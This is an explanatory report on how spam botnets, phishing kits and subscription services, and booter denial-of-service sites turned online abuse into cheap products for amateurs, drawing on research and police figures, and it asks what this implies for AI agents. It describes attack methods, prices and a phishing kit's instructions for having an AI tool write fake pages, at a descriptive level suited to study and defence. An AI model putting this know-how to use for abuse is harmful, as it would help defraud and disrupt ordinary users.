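# How Ready-Made Tools Moved Online Abuse from Experts to Amateurs, and What This Implies for AI Agents

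## What changes when an abuse tool becomes a commodity?

Online abuse includes spam (unwanted bulk messages), phishing (fake messages and websites that trick people into handing over passwords) and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. It also includes some uses of social bots, social media accounts that software runs partly or wholly. In the early years, anyone who wanted to do any of this on a large scale usually had to build the tools first, but that is no longer true. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a subscription to a website that carries out denial-of-service attacks on request starts at a few dollars a month. The customer needs little technical skill.

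Commoditization turns a tool that once required expert work into a standard product that anyone can get cheaply. Most of the newcomers it brings in are amateurs, meaning they could not build the abuse tools they use. An amateur in this sense may be a bored teenager or someone who lives off fraud.

The same change may now be under way with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, though opinions differ on how far it has gone. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), an assessment of online organised crime by the EU police agency Europol, says that AI tools lower the barrier to entry. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that people with little skill got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. The older tools have been in use far longer, so there is more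 history to judge them by.

### From craft to service

Hughes and colleagues trace the usual path starting in the 1980s, when a small number of fairly skilled people met on bulletin boards, wrote their own tools and tried to break into company and government networks. They succeeded surprisingly often. Crimes were few, but each did a good deal of damage. When the web brought in more people in the 1990s, the scene came to resemble a craft with masters and apprentices. The apprentices, or "skids", began with other people's tools, which they barely understood, and some of them eventually learned the trade.

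"Skid" is short for script kiddie, an insult that dates from the late 1980s. *Know Your Enemy* (2000), the Honeynet Project's guide for system administrators, gives a classic description of the script kiddie as "someone looking for the easy kill". It defines script kiddies more by their method than by their skill. Some could write their own tools and others could do little more than start a program, but all of them searched the internet at random for machines with one of a few known weaknesses. The Honeynet Project reasoned that an obscure computer would probably escape notice if only a handful of people searched this way. Once a large crowd had the same easy tools, the computer's owner could expect a probe sooner or later, however little the machine was worth.

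Abuse tools then went on sale. The first ones were hard to use, so buyers needed help setting them up and keeping them running, and a second market grew to provide that help. As the tools became more standard, sellers found it more profitable to bundle them with the labour. In this arrangement, called crime-as-a-service, the seller runs the tool and the customer only picks a target and pays.

Hughes and colleagues call the development since the 2000s an industrial transition, and the comparison fits the workers as well as the customers. Separate businesses took over separate steps of a crime. One might break into systems and sell the access, while another rented out a botnet, a set of hijacked computers or devices under one operator's control. Low-paid staff with almost no technical knowledge could run some of these businesses, so both the workers and the customers could be amateurs. Many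 of the staff ended up bored and overworked.

The experts at the start of the path need not be criminals. In the same account, academics, security companies and government agencies make most of the real technical discoveries, and the criminal underground is good at adapting them and making money from them. People also move along the path. According to Vu and colleagues, many operators of denial-of-service websites started as customers.

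### Kits, services and affiliates

A kit is packaged software that the buyer installs and runs. In 2021 Microsoft described how phishing kits differ from phishing services. The buyer of a kit pays once for a file of ready-made pages, but must still register a web address and set up the site. With a service, the operator provides and hosts the page, collects the passwords victims type in, and sends them to the customer.

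BulletProofLink, which Microsoft investigated, sold its tools in both forms. It offered more than 100 templates that imitated known brands. A single hosted link cost about $50 and a monthly subscription as much as $800, and new customers who signed up for the newsletter got 10 percent off their first order. The operators sent customers the stolen passwords once a week and kept a copy, which Microsoft calls double theft. The damage can therefore exceed what the customer takes, because the operators have the same passwords.

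An affiliate carries out attacks or sales with another group's tools for a share of the income. The best-known case is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes the business models. The group behind a ransomware service supplies the software, a channel for negotiating with victims and usually a website for publishing stolen data. The affiliate gets into the victim's network. The group used to take about 45 percent of the ransom, until competition pushed the figure down. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

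Affiliates are not necessarily amateurs. The NCSC and NCA attribute the ransomware group's modest cut partly to the affiliate's skill and larger share of the work. The least skilled groups tend to buy ransomware code outright (code for one strain, Dharma, was offered for as little as $2,000) because they lack the connections for anything more profitable, and they seldom extract large ransoms. In phishing, by contrast, the service suits the least skilled customers. Judging how skilled a tool's users are therefore requires knowing what work the seller leaves to them.

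When one group sells a tool and others use it, the sellers also may not know who carried out a particular attack. After an attack on the British postal company Royal Mail, the ransomware group LockBit denied responsibility until it worked out which of its affiliates had done it. British law makes writing and selling the software a separate offence from using it.

### Four quantities behind total harm

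Claims that a tool has "made things worse" often run together four quantities that can move in opposite directions. A simple identity keeps them apart:

total harm = offenders × attempts per offender × success rate × harm per success

Multiplying the first three terms gives the number of incidents. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build nine models of cyberattack from the same four factors and express the result as expected economic damage per year.

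Suppose that 100 experts each make 10 attempts, that half of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs its victim $10,000. Then 100,000 people buy a kit and also make 10 attempts each, but only a fifth of their attempts succeed. All the numbers are invented. The table gives the totals for two values of the harm from each buyer's success.

| | Experts | Buyers, $20 per success | Buyers, $1,000 per success |
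|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Attempts per offender | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Incidents | 500 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Total harm | $5 million | $4 million | $200 million |

Between the first column and the second, the number of offenders grows 1,000-fold, while the success rate falls to 40% of its earlier level and the harm per success to 0.2%. Incidents therefore rise 400-fold, but total harm falls by a fifth (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.8). A police force that counts complaints and an insurer that counts losses would correctly report opposite trends. The buyers would do as much total damage as the experts if each success caused $25 of harm. At $1,000 per success, they do 40 times the experts' damage with the same number of incidents, so even an accurate count of attacks can't be used to distinguish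 the second column from the third.

The experts may carry on as before when the buyers arrive. Total harm in the cheap case would then be $9 million, of which the kit added $4 million. Averages can also hide a few very bad cases. If one in every thousand of the buyers' successes costs $100,000 and the rest still cost $20, the typical victim's loss is unchanged, but those 200 incidents raise the buyers' total to about $24 million, six times the figure in the table.

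The success rate also has to be the share of all attempts that succeed, because an average of each person's rate can be far off. If one offender makes 100 attempts and succeeds in half, and another makes two and fails both times, they have 50 successes together. They average 51 attempts each, and their individual success rates average 25 percent. Multiplying those averages by two people gives 25.5 successes, about half the true number. This matters for online abuse because a few very active people usually account for much of the activity.

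Commoditization affects the four terms differently. Cheap kits mainly increase the number of offenders, and a service that automates the work can increase the number of attempts. The effect of commoditization on the success rate is harder to predict. A bought tool may be much better than anything its user could make, but a product with many customers also leaves the same traces wherever it is used. Microsoft used its study of BulletProofLink to recognise the kit, and thereby identify the campaigns of many separate customers.

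Murray and colleagues make similar distinctions for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. They separate a higher chance of success from a larger volume of attacks, and both from the ability to attack richer or better-defended victims. They asked nine security experts to estimate the uplift from AI in one type of attack. The estimates varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Even so, the result is awkward for the field, because a laboratory test of whether an attack works bears mainly on the chance of success, where the experts differed least.

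### The records and their blind spots

Nobody keeps a register of offenders, so researchers estimate the four quantities from traces that somebody left for another purpose.

Leaked customer databases come closest to a full list of a seller's customers and orders. Their main weakness is that each covers one business for one period, and only because somebody happened to break into it. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of offenders. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) uses the leaked database of nulled.io, a forum where people traded stolen accounts and hacking tools. Between January 2015 and May 2016, about 600,000 people registered, about 300,000 posted and 33,127 started a discussion. Roughly a third of those who started one revealed a crime at least once. Depending on the definition, the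 value for "offenders" in the identity could therefore be 600,000 or about 11,000.

Forum posts show what people ask for, sell and complain about over many years. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages. Such data misses offenders who never post publicly, and many of the people who do post may never commit an offence. A language model classified a quarter of opening posts on nulled.io as clearly about crime and about four in ten as a grey area. Hoheisel and colleagues found that the model was 83 percent accurate on 100 posts they had labelled by hand.

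Researchers put decoy servers online that look useful to attackers, then monitor them. The servers record the dates and targets of real attacks, but only those that pass through them. Their records can also count a scan as an attack. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared ten data sets on denial-of-service attacks and found more differences than similarities. Two decoy networks that monitored the same type of attack showed opposite trends in 2023. One answered from about 30 internet addresses and the other from 65, which are very few for measuring attacks across the whole internet.

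In a test purchase, researchers or police buy a tool and try it, ideally against their own equipment. This is the best evidence of whether the tool works as advertised. But the testers don't learn how many other people bought it or what they did with it, and they can buy only from sellers whom a stranger can find.

Company reports draw on data that outsiders cannot get, but each company sees only its own customers, and most have something to sell. Hiesgen and colleagues read 24 industry reports on denial-of-service attacks, mostly about 2022. Even the most detailed reports did not explain clearly how the company had identified an attack, and some highlighted the most alarming figures. An increase of 500 percent could be a small absolute change. The security company F5 was one of the exceptions, reporting a 9.7 percent fall in attacks. Hughes and colleagues have a similar worry about security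 vendors' accounts of criminal AI use, which can make a few experiments look like a major phenomenon. They add that AI companies' own reports also rest on data that are mostly not public.

Criminals also publish figures, which have their own bias. Ransomware groups name victims on their websites to pressure them, so the lists leave out those who paid, as the NCSC and NCA note. Researchers usually address such problems by combining records that have different flaws. To study police action against denial-of-service websites, Vu and colleagues combined data on visits to the seized sites with data from two decoy networks, a security company's attack records, the operators' own published counts, and posts and chat messages from the sites' users.

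## How did spam and phishing become things anyone could buy?

Spam began as a form of direct mail. An email costs almost nothing to send, so advertisers began mailing in bulk soon after email appeared. They needed little more than a mailing program and a list of addresses. In 2003 the *Wall Street Journal* investigated one of them, Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer". He had advertised a herbal stimulant in ten million messages and, if the reported rate is right, sold it about 3,600 times.

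Mail providers responded by blacklisting internet addresses known for sending spam and refusing their mail. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how spammers then needed computers with a clean record and turned to other people's machines, which led to large botnets. Filters that examined the text of a message also forced spammers to vary every copy and to send more copies. By 2008, one estimate put worldwide spam at more than 120 billion messages a day.

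The defences had made spam a job for experts. A mailing program and a list of addresses were no longer enough to get much spam delivered, and few people could build a botnet. Those who could build one were able to rent it to others.

### A botnet for rent

Cutwail, which appeared in 2007, was among the largest botnets. The shutdown of the hosting company McColo disrupted it in 2008, but by one estimate it sent 46.5 percent of the world's spam in May 2009. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, gives an unusually full view of the business. In August 2010 the researchers persuaded hosting companies to take more than 20 of Cutwail's servers offline, and gained access to 16 servers containing databases, program code and an instruction manual. They also obtained a complete copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum where spammers traded.

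Cutwail's customers worked through a website in Russian or English. They wrote a message, chose an address list and set a starting time, and the botnet sent the spam. Anyone who got stuck could read the manual or contact the support team. The table shows who did the other work and what it cost in 2010. Most of the prices are those advertised on the forum.

| Work | Who did it | Price or pay |
|---|---|---|
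| Mailing software and control servers | A core group, perhaps Cutwail's creators | $10,000 a month for 100 million messages a day, or $100–500 per million for small orders |
| Infecting computers | Separate groups, chiefly the one behind a program called Pushdo | Per 1,000 computers: about $13 in Asia, $35 in Europe, $125 in the US |
| Collecting addresses | List sellers | $25–50 per million |
| Writing and launching the campaign | The spammer who rented the botnet | With the pharmacy programme SpamIt, 40 percent of each sale |
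| Running the shop | An affiliate programme such as SpamIt | The rest of the sale |

The spammer in the fourth row was an affiliate who sent the emails, while the shop handled the pills and the payments. The shop needed a bank to process card payments, and defenders later exploited that dependence.

Newly infected computers were in constant demand because they lost their value quickly. Three-quarters of Cutwail's bots were on a blacklist within six hours of coming online, and forum members complained that a botnet could lose half its machines in a day. Cutwail had about 121,000 bots online on an average day. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate that its operators repeatedly paid between $1,500 and $15,000 to keep it at that size. More than a third of the machines were in India, possibly because infections there were cheap.

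From June 2009 to August 2010, the servers recorded 1.7 trillion delivery attempts. Mail servers accepted 517 billion of these messages, or 30 percent, and many of those must have ended up in spam folders. The researchers put the operators' profit for the period at $1.7 million to $4.2 million. The lower figure equals the price of 517 billion messages at the bulk rental rate of about $3.33 per million, so it may be closer to revenue than to profit. It is also modest for a business that had recently sent nearly half the world's spam.

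Customers who rented the same botnet got different results. One, who used it mostly for phishing, ran eight copies of the software, used machines at 2.25 million internet addresses, and sent 98 billion messages. Another, who advertised diplomas, sent 155 billion with two copies and about 57,000 internet addresses. The first customer apparently used the default email lists, which may have come free with the software, and left most of the machines idle. The most successful customers had lists of valid email addresses that nobody else was using.

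Buyers could therefore purchase the technical work, but they had to supply their own judgement. Spamdot.biz, the forum where people recommended such services, was also hard to join. It had 1,929 members, and a newcomer needed referrals from three established members or a recommendation from two of the most trusted. An amateur could probably have operated Cutwail's website, but would have had trouble getting into the forum and paying $10,000 a month. People with smaller budgets could place small orders, at 30 to 150 times the bulk price per message.

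### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

Such prices made sense only if enough recipients bought something, and only the spammers knew how many did. Kanich and colleagues found out by taking over a small part of Storm, another large botnet. In Storm, some hijacked computers relayed orders from the operators' servers to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which joined the botnet as relays. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The messages would have gone out anyway, so the study added no spam, and people who clicked were safer than they would otherwise have been.

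The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the machines tried to send 347.6 million messages, of which mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million. The copied pharmacy received 10,522 visits, and the researchers counted the 28 that reached the purchase page as sales. All but one were for male-enhancement products, and together the orders would have brought in $2,731.88.

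That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. If Carmack's figure is right, he needed about 2,800. The products and the evidence differ too much for a strict comparison, but filters had clearly not put spammers out of business by making sales rare. A campaign pays as long as

chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending one message

The pharmacy spam earned $2,731.88 from 347.6 million messages, or $7.86 per million. An affiliate who kept half would get $3.93. At the time, sending a million messages through someone else's botnet cost about $80, so a paying customer would have lost about $76 per million. Botnet owners, however, spent almost nothing to send another million, because other people paid for the computers and electricity. Nearly all of the $3.93 would be profit, and they could earn more by sending more. If a better filter halved the chance of a sale, they could make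 up for it by sending twice as many messages.

Paper mail costs at least $250 per thousand letters and draws a response from about 2 percent of recipients, according to Kanich and colleagues. If its letters led to sales as rarely as Storm's emails did, a mail-order company would spend about $3.1 million on postage and printing for each sale.

The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. Addresses that Storm harvested from infected computers turned up in both the pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm itself, but not in Storm's smaller campaigns, which may have been for paying customers. The study covered only about 1.5 percent of the botnet, so the researchers scaled up their results to estimate revenue for all of Storm at roughly $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if the campaign never stopped. The estimate rests on 28 sales,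 and the researchers warn strongly against applying their rates to other spam.

With that warning in mind, we can compare Storm's results with Cutwail's prices two years later. A customer with Storm's results and a 40 percent commission would have earned $3.14 per million messages, slightly less than Cutwail's bulk price and a small fraction of its price for small orders. To profit from selling pills through a rented botnet, a customer would have needed better results than Storm's. Most of Cutwail's customers were not selling pills. Customers used 16 of the rented copies of the software for phishing and two for pharmacy advertising.

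Spam's share of email has since fallen a lot. The security company Symantec counted more than 89 percent of all email in 2010 as spam and attributed 88 percent of that spam to botnets, according to Stone-Gross and colleagues. Kaspersky, another security company, put spam's share at 56 percent for 2017 (reported in Bisson 2018) and 44.99 percent for 2025 (Kaspersky 2026). There were therefore about eight spam messages for every legitimate one in 2010, and about 0.8 in 2025. However, Symantec and Kaspersky measured different customers' email, and spam's share also falls when people send more legitimate email, so the number of spam messages may have fallen much less.

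### Phishing kits that stole from their users

Phishing kits were simpler, and many were free. By 2008 a phisher could download a complete copy of a bank's website and change one line so that the stolen passwords went to his own email address.

In *There is No Free Phish*, Cova, Kruegel and Vigna investigated why people gave phishing kits away. Over two months in 2008, they collected 353 different working kits from sites that offered them for free and another 150 from live phishing sites. They ran each kit on an isolated computer, used a program to fill in its forms with invented data, and recorded every address the kit sent the data to. Then they checked whether those addresses were visible in the kit's code.

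Slightly more than a third of the free kits, 129 in all, contained at least one hidden address. These kits sent everything the victims typed to that address, which probably belonged to the kit's author, as well as to the person who had set up the kit. Some authors had added reassuring comments to discourage users from changing that part of the code.

The kits from active sites show that this worked. Of the 150 kits, 61 had a hidden recipient, and 20 of those sent data to the same people as kits from the free download sites. The phishers had evidently put these kits online without noticing the hidden recipient. The sample probably leans towards beginners, because the researchers could find a kit only if the phisher had forgotten to delete the package from the server. They found no kits on the type of web address that takes the most planning to set up, and suggest that experienced phishers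 hide their tools better.

Cova and colleagues conclude that the kits had two kinds of victims, the people who typed in their passwords and the inexperienced phishers. The phisher found a server, sent the messages and took most of the risk of arrest, while the kit's author got the same data without doing that work. He had no reason to charge for the kit, because fewer people would then have collected data for him. It didn't matter to him whether any of them made money, and a thousand bad phishers who each caught two or three victims were as useful to him as a few good ones.

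An amateur's incompetence therefore did little to protect victims. Amateurs who never worked out how to use a stolen card number had still passed it to someone who probably could. BulletProofLink's operators later collected the data their customers stole in the same way, even though those customers were paying for the service.

Free phishing services have also survived. Sniper Dz, which investigators dismantled in 2026, charged its users nothing. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked it to more than 140,000 phishing websites in a year and found that its operators also collected the passwords its users stole. According to the security company Group-IB, the operators could also make money from visitors who did not give up a password by redirecting them to other scams, such as costly text-message subscriptions.

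### Phishing by subscription

Paid services took over more of the work of phishing. LabHost, which started in 2021, let subscribers choose from ready-made copies of well-known websites or order new ones. The main figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide*, published when the police seized the service in April 2024. A subscription that let users target victims in any country cost £200 to £300 a month. By the beginning of 2024, LabHost had 2,000 paying users, who had created more than 40,000 fraudulent sites. Just under 70,000 people in Britain had entered their details on these sites. Worldwide, the service had collected 480,000 card numbers, 64,000 PINs and more than a million passwords.

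LabHost took in just under £1 million over its lifetime. That is less than £500 per user, or about two months of the worldwide subscription, so many customers must have left quickly or bought something cheaper. The Metropolitan Police's *Met brings leader of fraud platform to justice* reports that a prosecutor put losses at more than £100 million when Zak Coyne, who had led the service, was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. On these figures, LabHost earned about £1 for every £100 that victims lost. The average of £50,000 in losses per user is a poor guide to a typical user, though, because a few very active ones may account for most of the total.

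Lighthouse, a Chinese service, was larger and sold tools for phishing by text message, typically about a delayed parcel or an unpaid road toll. On November 12, 2025, Google sued 25 unnamed people over it. Krebs on Security (2025) describes a kit that was simple enough for novices and could load a stolen card into an Apple or Google mobile wallet. According to the website Botcrawl, the security company Netcraft found prices from $88 a week to more than $1,500 a year. Citing the lawsuit, heise online's *Google sues phishing cartel* reports that the sellers advertised a support staff of more than 300.

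Google's *A dual strategy* estimates that there were more than one million victims in over 120 countries, and between 12.7 million and 115 million stolen cards in the United States alone. The upper figure is nine times the lower, so the card estimate is evidently rough. The statement does not give the number of customers. The court complaint has firmer counts of websites. Michigan Public (2025) cites 32,094 sites that imitated the US Postal Service between July 2023 and October 2024, an average of about 2,000 a month.

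Google sued the makers of a similar Chinese kit, Outsider, in June 2026. A licence cost $88 a week or $200 a month, and customers could order it from an automated account on the messaging app Telegram (The Hacker News, 2026). The kit had more than 290 templates. Google's complaint divides the people behind it into groups that wrote the software, supplied lists of targets, provided the means to send bulk texts, turned stolen data into money, and recruited new members. Apart from recruiting, these are much the same jobs as in a Cutwail campaign. All five groups belonged to one network, so a customer had fewer suppliers to find.

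Estimates of the damage differ enormously. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* mentions hundreds of thousands of victims and losses "estimated in the millions". The FBI estimates 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023. That is about $490 per card, so investigators may have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount instead of adding up actual losses.

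Outsider also came with step-by-step instructions for using AI. Customers could have Google's Gemini or another AI tool write the code of a web page, then paste it into the kit to turn it into a working phishing site. An amateur could therefore go beyond the seller's catalogue and have a page made for any pretext he thought of. In *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, the security company CrowdStrike reports that Tycoon2FA's operators also used generative AI, in their case to produce convincing decoy pages quickly.

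In both cases AI wrote web pages, a task that templates had already made easy. The customer still needed phone numbers, a way to send the texts and a way to turn card numbers into money. Google calls Outsider "AI-powered", but its figures do not separate sites made with AI from those made with templates, so we cannot tell from them how many more people fell victim because of the AI pages.

### More senders, fewer messages per theft

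Nobody has counted spammers and phishers over the whole period, but the number of people with access to professional tools almost certainly grew. LabHost alone had about as many paying users as the Spamdot.biz forum had members. The forum required referrals, while LabHost charged a monthly fee and Outsider took orders through a bot. The initial price for a customer also fell, from $10,000 for a month of Cutwail's bulk service to $88 for a week of Outsider.

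The number of messages did not grow at the same pace. Android users received 2.5 million texts linking to Outsider's sites in two weeks of May 2026, by Google's count. Cutwail delivered 87.7 billion emails in less than four weeks of 2010. Google's count leaves out iPhones and other channels, but even a hundred times as many texts would equal less than 1% of Cutwail's emails.

Phishing needs far fewer messages than spam for each success. By the FBI's estimate, Outsider's customers stole about 50,000 cards in an average two-week period. Even if they sent a hundred times as many texts as Google counted, they got one card for roughly every 5,000 messages. Storm's pharmacy campaign needed 12.4 million messages for one sale, and its most successful campaign to infect computers needed about 180,000 for each person who ran the program. The Outsider figure combines two rough estimates from different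 periods and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but phishing would still need fewer messages than either Storm campaign. Each success also does more harm, since a pharmacy customer chose to spend about $100, while a phishing victim loses control of a card or an account.

The quality of a fake website no longer reveals much about the person using it. Even the free kits of 2008 contained complete copies of real sites, so a beginner's page could look as good as an expert's. Subscription services added hosting, new templates and, in Outsider's case, a dashboard that showed how well a campaign was doing. Cutwail's least efficient large customer had made poor choices about address lists and the use of machines, and later sellers increasingly made those kinds of decisions for their customers.

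## Who bought denial-of-service attacks, and did attacks multiply?

Denial-of-service attacks became even easier to buy than phishing. A phisher who rents a ready-made site still has to reach victims and turn stolen card numbers into money. Someone who wants to knock a rival out of an online game needs only the outage, which he can order from a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks by subscription. The name comes from "booting" a player out of a game. Many sellers call the service a stresser instead, implying that customers use it to test their own servers.

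### Ordering an attack

*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) describes how customers buy attacks. They find a booter through a web search or forum advertisement, open an account, pay with PayPal or Bitcoin, and enter the target's address in a web form. The booter then carries out the attack. Subscribers can launch as many attacks as they like, but their plan limits how long each attack lasts (from 30 seconds to three hours) and how many can run at once.

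*Exploring the provision of online booter services* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016) found 63 booter websites in 2014. Their cheapest subscriptions had a median price of $4 a month and typically allowed ten-minute attacks on one target at a time. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) gives $10 to $20 as the typical price for a month of attacks that can cut off a home connection or a website without special protection.

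The operator needs little equipment, because other people's computers produce most of the traffic. The usual method is called reflection. The booter's server sends small requests to badly configured computers around the internet and forges the return address, so the replies go to the victim. According to Hutchings and Clayton, a reply is often 10 to 20 times as large as the request, and one server can overwhelm many victims at once. Most booters therefore rented ordinary servers instead of using a botnet.

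Some sellers had no attack servers of their own and resold the capacity of larger booters. After police seized booter sites in 2022 and 2023, Vu and colleagues could see the automated orders that other programs kept sending to those sites. Ninety-seven percent of the orders went to ten suppliers.

### Students with a side business

Hutchings and Clayton also tried to contact the people behind all 63 sites, mostly through the sites' customer-support forms, and received 13 responses. Nine of the ten who gave their age were between 16 and 24, and eight of the ten were students.

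Seven of the ten rated their technical skills as advanced, but the business didn't always require such skills, and some of the sellers were amateurs too. One operator had paid "some kid from the UK" $40 for his website's code. He said the result was sloppy, but that "all you really need is a nice-looking theme". Another had begun by renting attack capacity and later paid someone to set up his servers.

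Eight respondents said they mainly wanted to help people test networks. One of the franker respondents said his customers included "kids who want to feel like they are hackers". Those who agreed to take part may have wanted to justify themselves, so their stated motives are less reliable than their ages.

Running a booter was good money for a student. Hutchings and Clayton estimate that a typical site took in between $3,700 and $5,400 a month, assuming about 1,000 active accounts on the cheapest plan. Two operators claimed to make between $200 and $500 a day. Leaked accounts show that one booter, Asylum Stresser, earned less. It made $35,382 in 18 months, or just under $2,000 a month.

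The best-known booter, vDOS, did far better. Krebs on Security's *Israeli Online Attack Service 'vDOS' Earned $600,000 in Two Years* (2016), which drew on a leaked database, reported that the service had tens of thousands of paying customers and had carried out more than 150,000 attacks. Israeli police then arrested its two alleged creators, both 18, SC Magazine reported.

Dividing the income by the number of attacks gives about $4 per attack, which is far too high. Krebs, quoted by Slashdot, explains that the owners had apparently erased all attack records from before the end of March 2016, so the income covers two years but the attack count covers only about four months. Collier and colleagues counted 169,845 attacks in the vDOS logs for the 12 weeks from May 1, 2016, or about 2,000 a day. At that rate, vDOS would have carried out almost 1.5 million attacks in two years and earned about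 40 cents per attack.

### "I don't have bitcoins"

Karami and colleagues had data on three booters. Hackers had leaked the databases of Asylum Stresser and Lizard Stresser, and the researchers collected the third set themselves from a booter that publicly displayed its users and attacks. They call this booter VDO, after the first three letters of its web address. It was almost certainly vDOS, whose income per attack was nearly the same. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the others.

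| | Asylum Stresser | Lizard Stresser | VDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 18 months, 2011–2013 | First two weeks, 2014–2015 | 8 weeks, 2014–2015 |
| Registered users | 26,075 | 12,935 | 11,975 |
| Paying subscribers | 3,963 | 176 | 2,779 |
| Income | $35,382 | $3,368 | $52,773 (estimate) |
| Attacks | 483,373 | 15,998 | 138,010 |
| Different targets | 142,473 | 3,907 | 38,539 |
| Share of users who paid | 15% | 1% | 23% |
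| Attacks per subscriber | 122 | 91 | 50 |
| Income per attack | 7 cents | 21 cents | 38 cents |

Most people who registered never paid. The share who paid was especially low at Lizard Stresser, and Karami and colleagues think one reason is that it accepted only Bitcoin, while the other two booters took PayPal at least some of the time. Of Lizard Stresser's 225 support requests, 42 came from people who wanted to pay with PayPal. One person wrote that they were "a huge fan" and eager to buy, "but I don't have bitcoins". Many others may have signed up out of curiosity, because the group behind the booter had just become famous for attacking the PlayStation and Xbox networks at Christmas.

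Customers also took few precautions. After police seized dozens of booters in December 2022, Vu and colleagues could observe who still tried to visit them. Only 2.3 percent of visits came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's internet address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By comparison, people use such tools for more than 60 percent of transactions at services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency. Some visitors may only have wanted to see the police notice, but experienced criminals would probably have hidden their addresses even for that.

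Subscribers used booters heavily, averaging 50 to 122 attacks each, though these averages are rough because they cover different periods and some booters also let people try an attack for free. In the survey by Hutchings and Clayton, the average ranged from 10 attacks per account in a month at one booter to 483 at another. Cheap subscriptions thus increased two terms of the identity, because more people could attack and each further attack cost a subscriber nothing.

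### Five minutes offline

Most victims were home users. Karami and colleagues found that most targets of the three booters were home connections and game servers, though a few were government, media and police websites. Collier and colleagues cite a study of reflected attacks in which home users made up 98 percent of victims in Britain, 89 percent in both the United States and Germany, and 71 percent in France. More than half of the attacks lasted less than five minutes.

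The average attack from VDO lasted 27 minutes. This may be consistent with the other figure, since a few attacks lasting an hour or more would raise the average a lot. Five minutes is long enough to decide a match. Six of the operators whom Hutchings and Clayton surveyed estimated what their customers attacked. On average, they said that 40 percent of attacks targeted individual internet users or organisations, 37 percent targeted game servers, and 16 percent targeted the voice-chat servers that teams use during a game. Their estimates varied widely (from 1 to 95 percent for users and organisations), so the averages are only a rough guide.

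Extortion is an older use of denial-of-service attacks. It worked best against businesses that were especially vulnerable to an outage at a particular time, such as betting websites before a big sporting event. The attacker had to find such a business, keep it offline and collect the money. Someone attacking an opponent in a quarrel over a game doesn't have to do any of this, and neither did the teenagers who, according to Vu and colleagues, disrupted online exams at their schools.

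Extortion hasn't disappeared. A 2026 police statement quoted in PC Gamer's *"DDoS is not a game. It's a crime!" Europol targets the youth* lists it among customers' motives, alongside curiosity, political causes and the wish to harm a competitor, but doesn't estimate how common each motive is. The household victims in the leaked databases suggest that extortion was rare among booter customers in the 2010s, since households are poor targets for it.

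"Mostly home users" fairly describes the victims of booters, but not of all denial-of-service attacks. Collier and colleagues also cite researchers who included other kinds of denial-of-service attack and found that most targets were web servers.

### Five years of decoy records

The best long-term count of attacks comes from decoy servers that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has run since 2014. They imitate the badly configured computers that booters use for reflection, but do not pass on the flood. The researchers count an attack when a decoy receives more than five packets aimed at the same victim, and treat anything smaller as a scan.

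Collier and colleagues analysed nearly five years of these records. In Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Poland, the number of attacks stayed flat until the start of 2017 and then grew steadily through 2018. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the worldwide totals from June 2016 to April 2019. Its trend starts at about 29,000 attacks a week and rises by 1 percent a week, or about 68 percent a year. At that pace, the weekly number would have nearly quadrupled by the end of 2018.

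They also report that attacks rise in school holidays, which would fit a young clientele, but the evidence for a rise is weaker than this suggests. Their model's estimate of the Easter effect is almost zero and statistically insignificant. The U.S. Justice Department (2018) described the Christmas season as a traditional peak for attacks on gaming, but Vu and colleagues found significantly fewer attacks around Christmas 2021 in two of their four data sets. The operators' ages and the game servers among the targets are better evidence of who the customers were.

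The decoys also record some methods of attack much more completely than others. Collier and colleagues compared their decoy records with the logs of Webstresser, a large booter. The decoys had recorded 97 percent of its attacks by three methods but only 9 percent of those by its most popular method, and so only a third of its reflected attacks overall. If a booter switched from the popular method to one of those three, its recorded attacks would increase more than tenfold even if it carried out no more than before.

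Most of the growth in 2017 and 2018 came from one of the three methods that the decoys covered well, so some of it could reflect a change of method. But most booters also publish running totals of their attacks by every method, and these totals also rose after Collier and colleagues began collecting them in November 2017. Operators could inflate the totals to impress customers. The researchers caught a few who did, but found no sign of invented data at the ten busiest booters. The growth was probably real, though perhaps smaller than the decoy records suggest.

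From 2019 the decoys became a less reliable measure of how many attacks took place. The booters' own totals kept rising while the number of reflected attacks levelled off. Collier and colleagues believe that operators were turning to botnets, which send traffic straight to the victim and bypass the decoys. Vu and colleagues report that by late 2022 the same decoy network recorded only about 45,000 attacks a week. That is less than half the level the earlier trend implies for the end of 2018.

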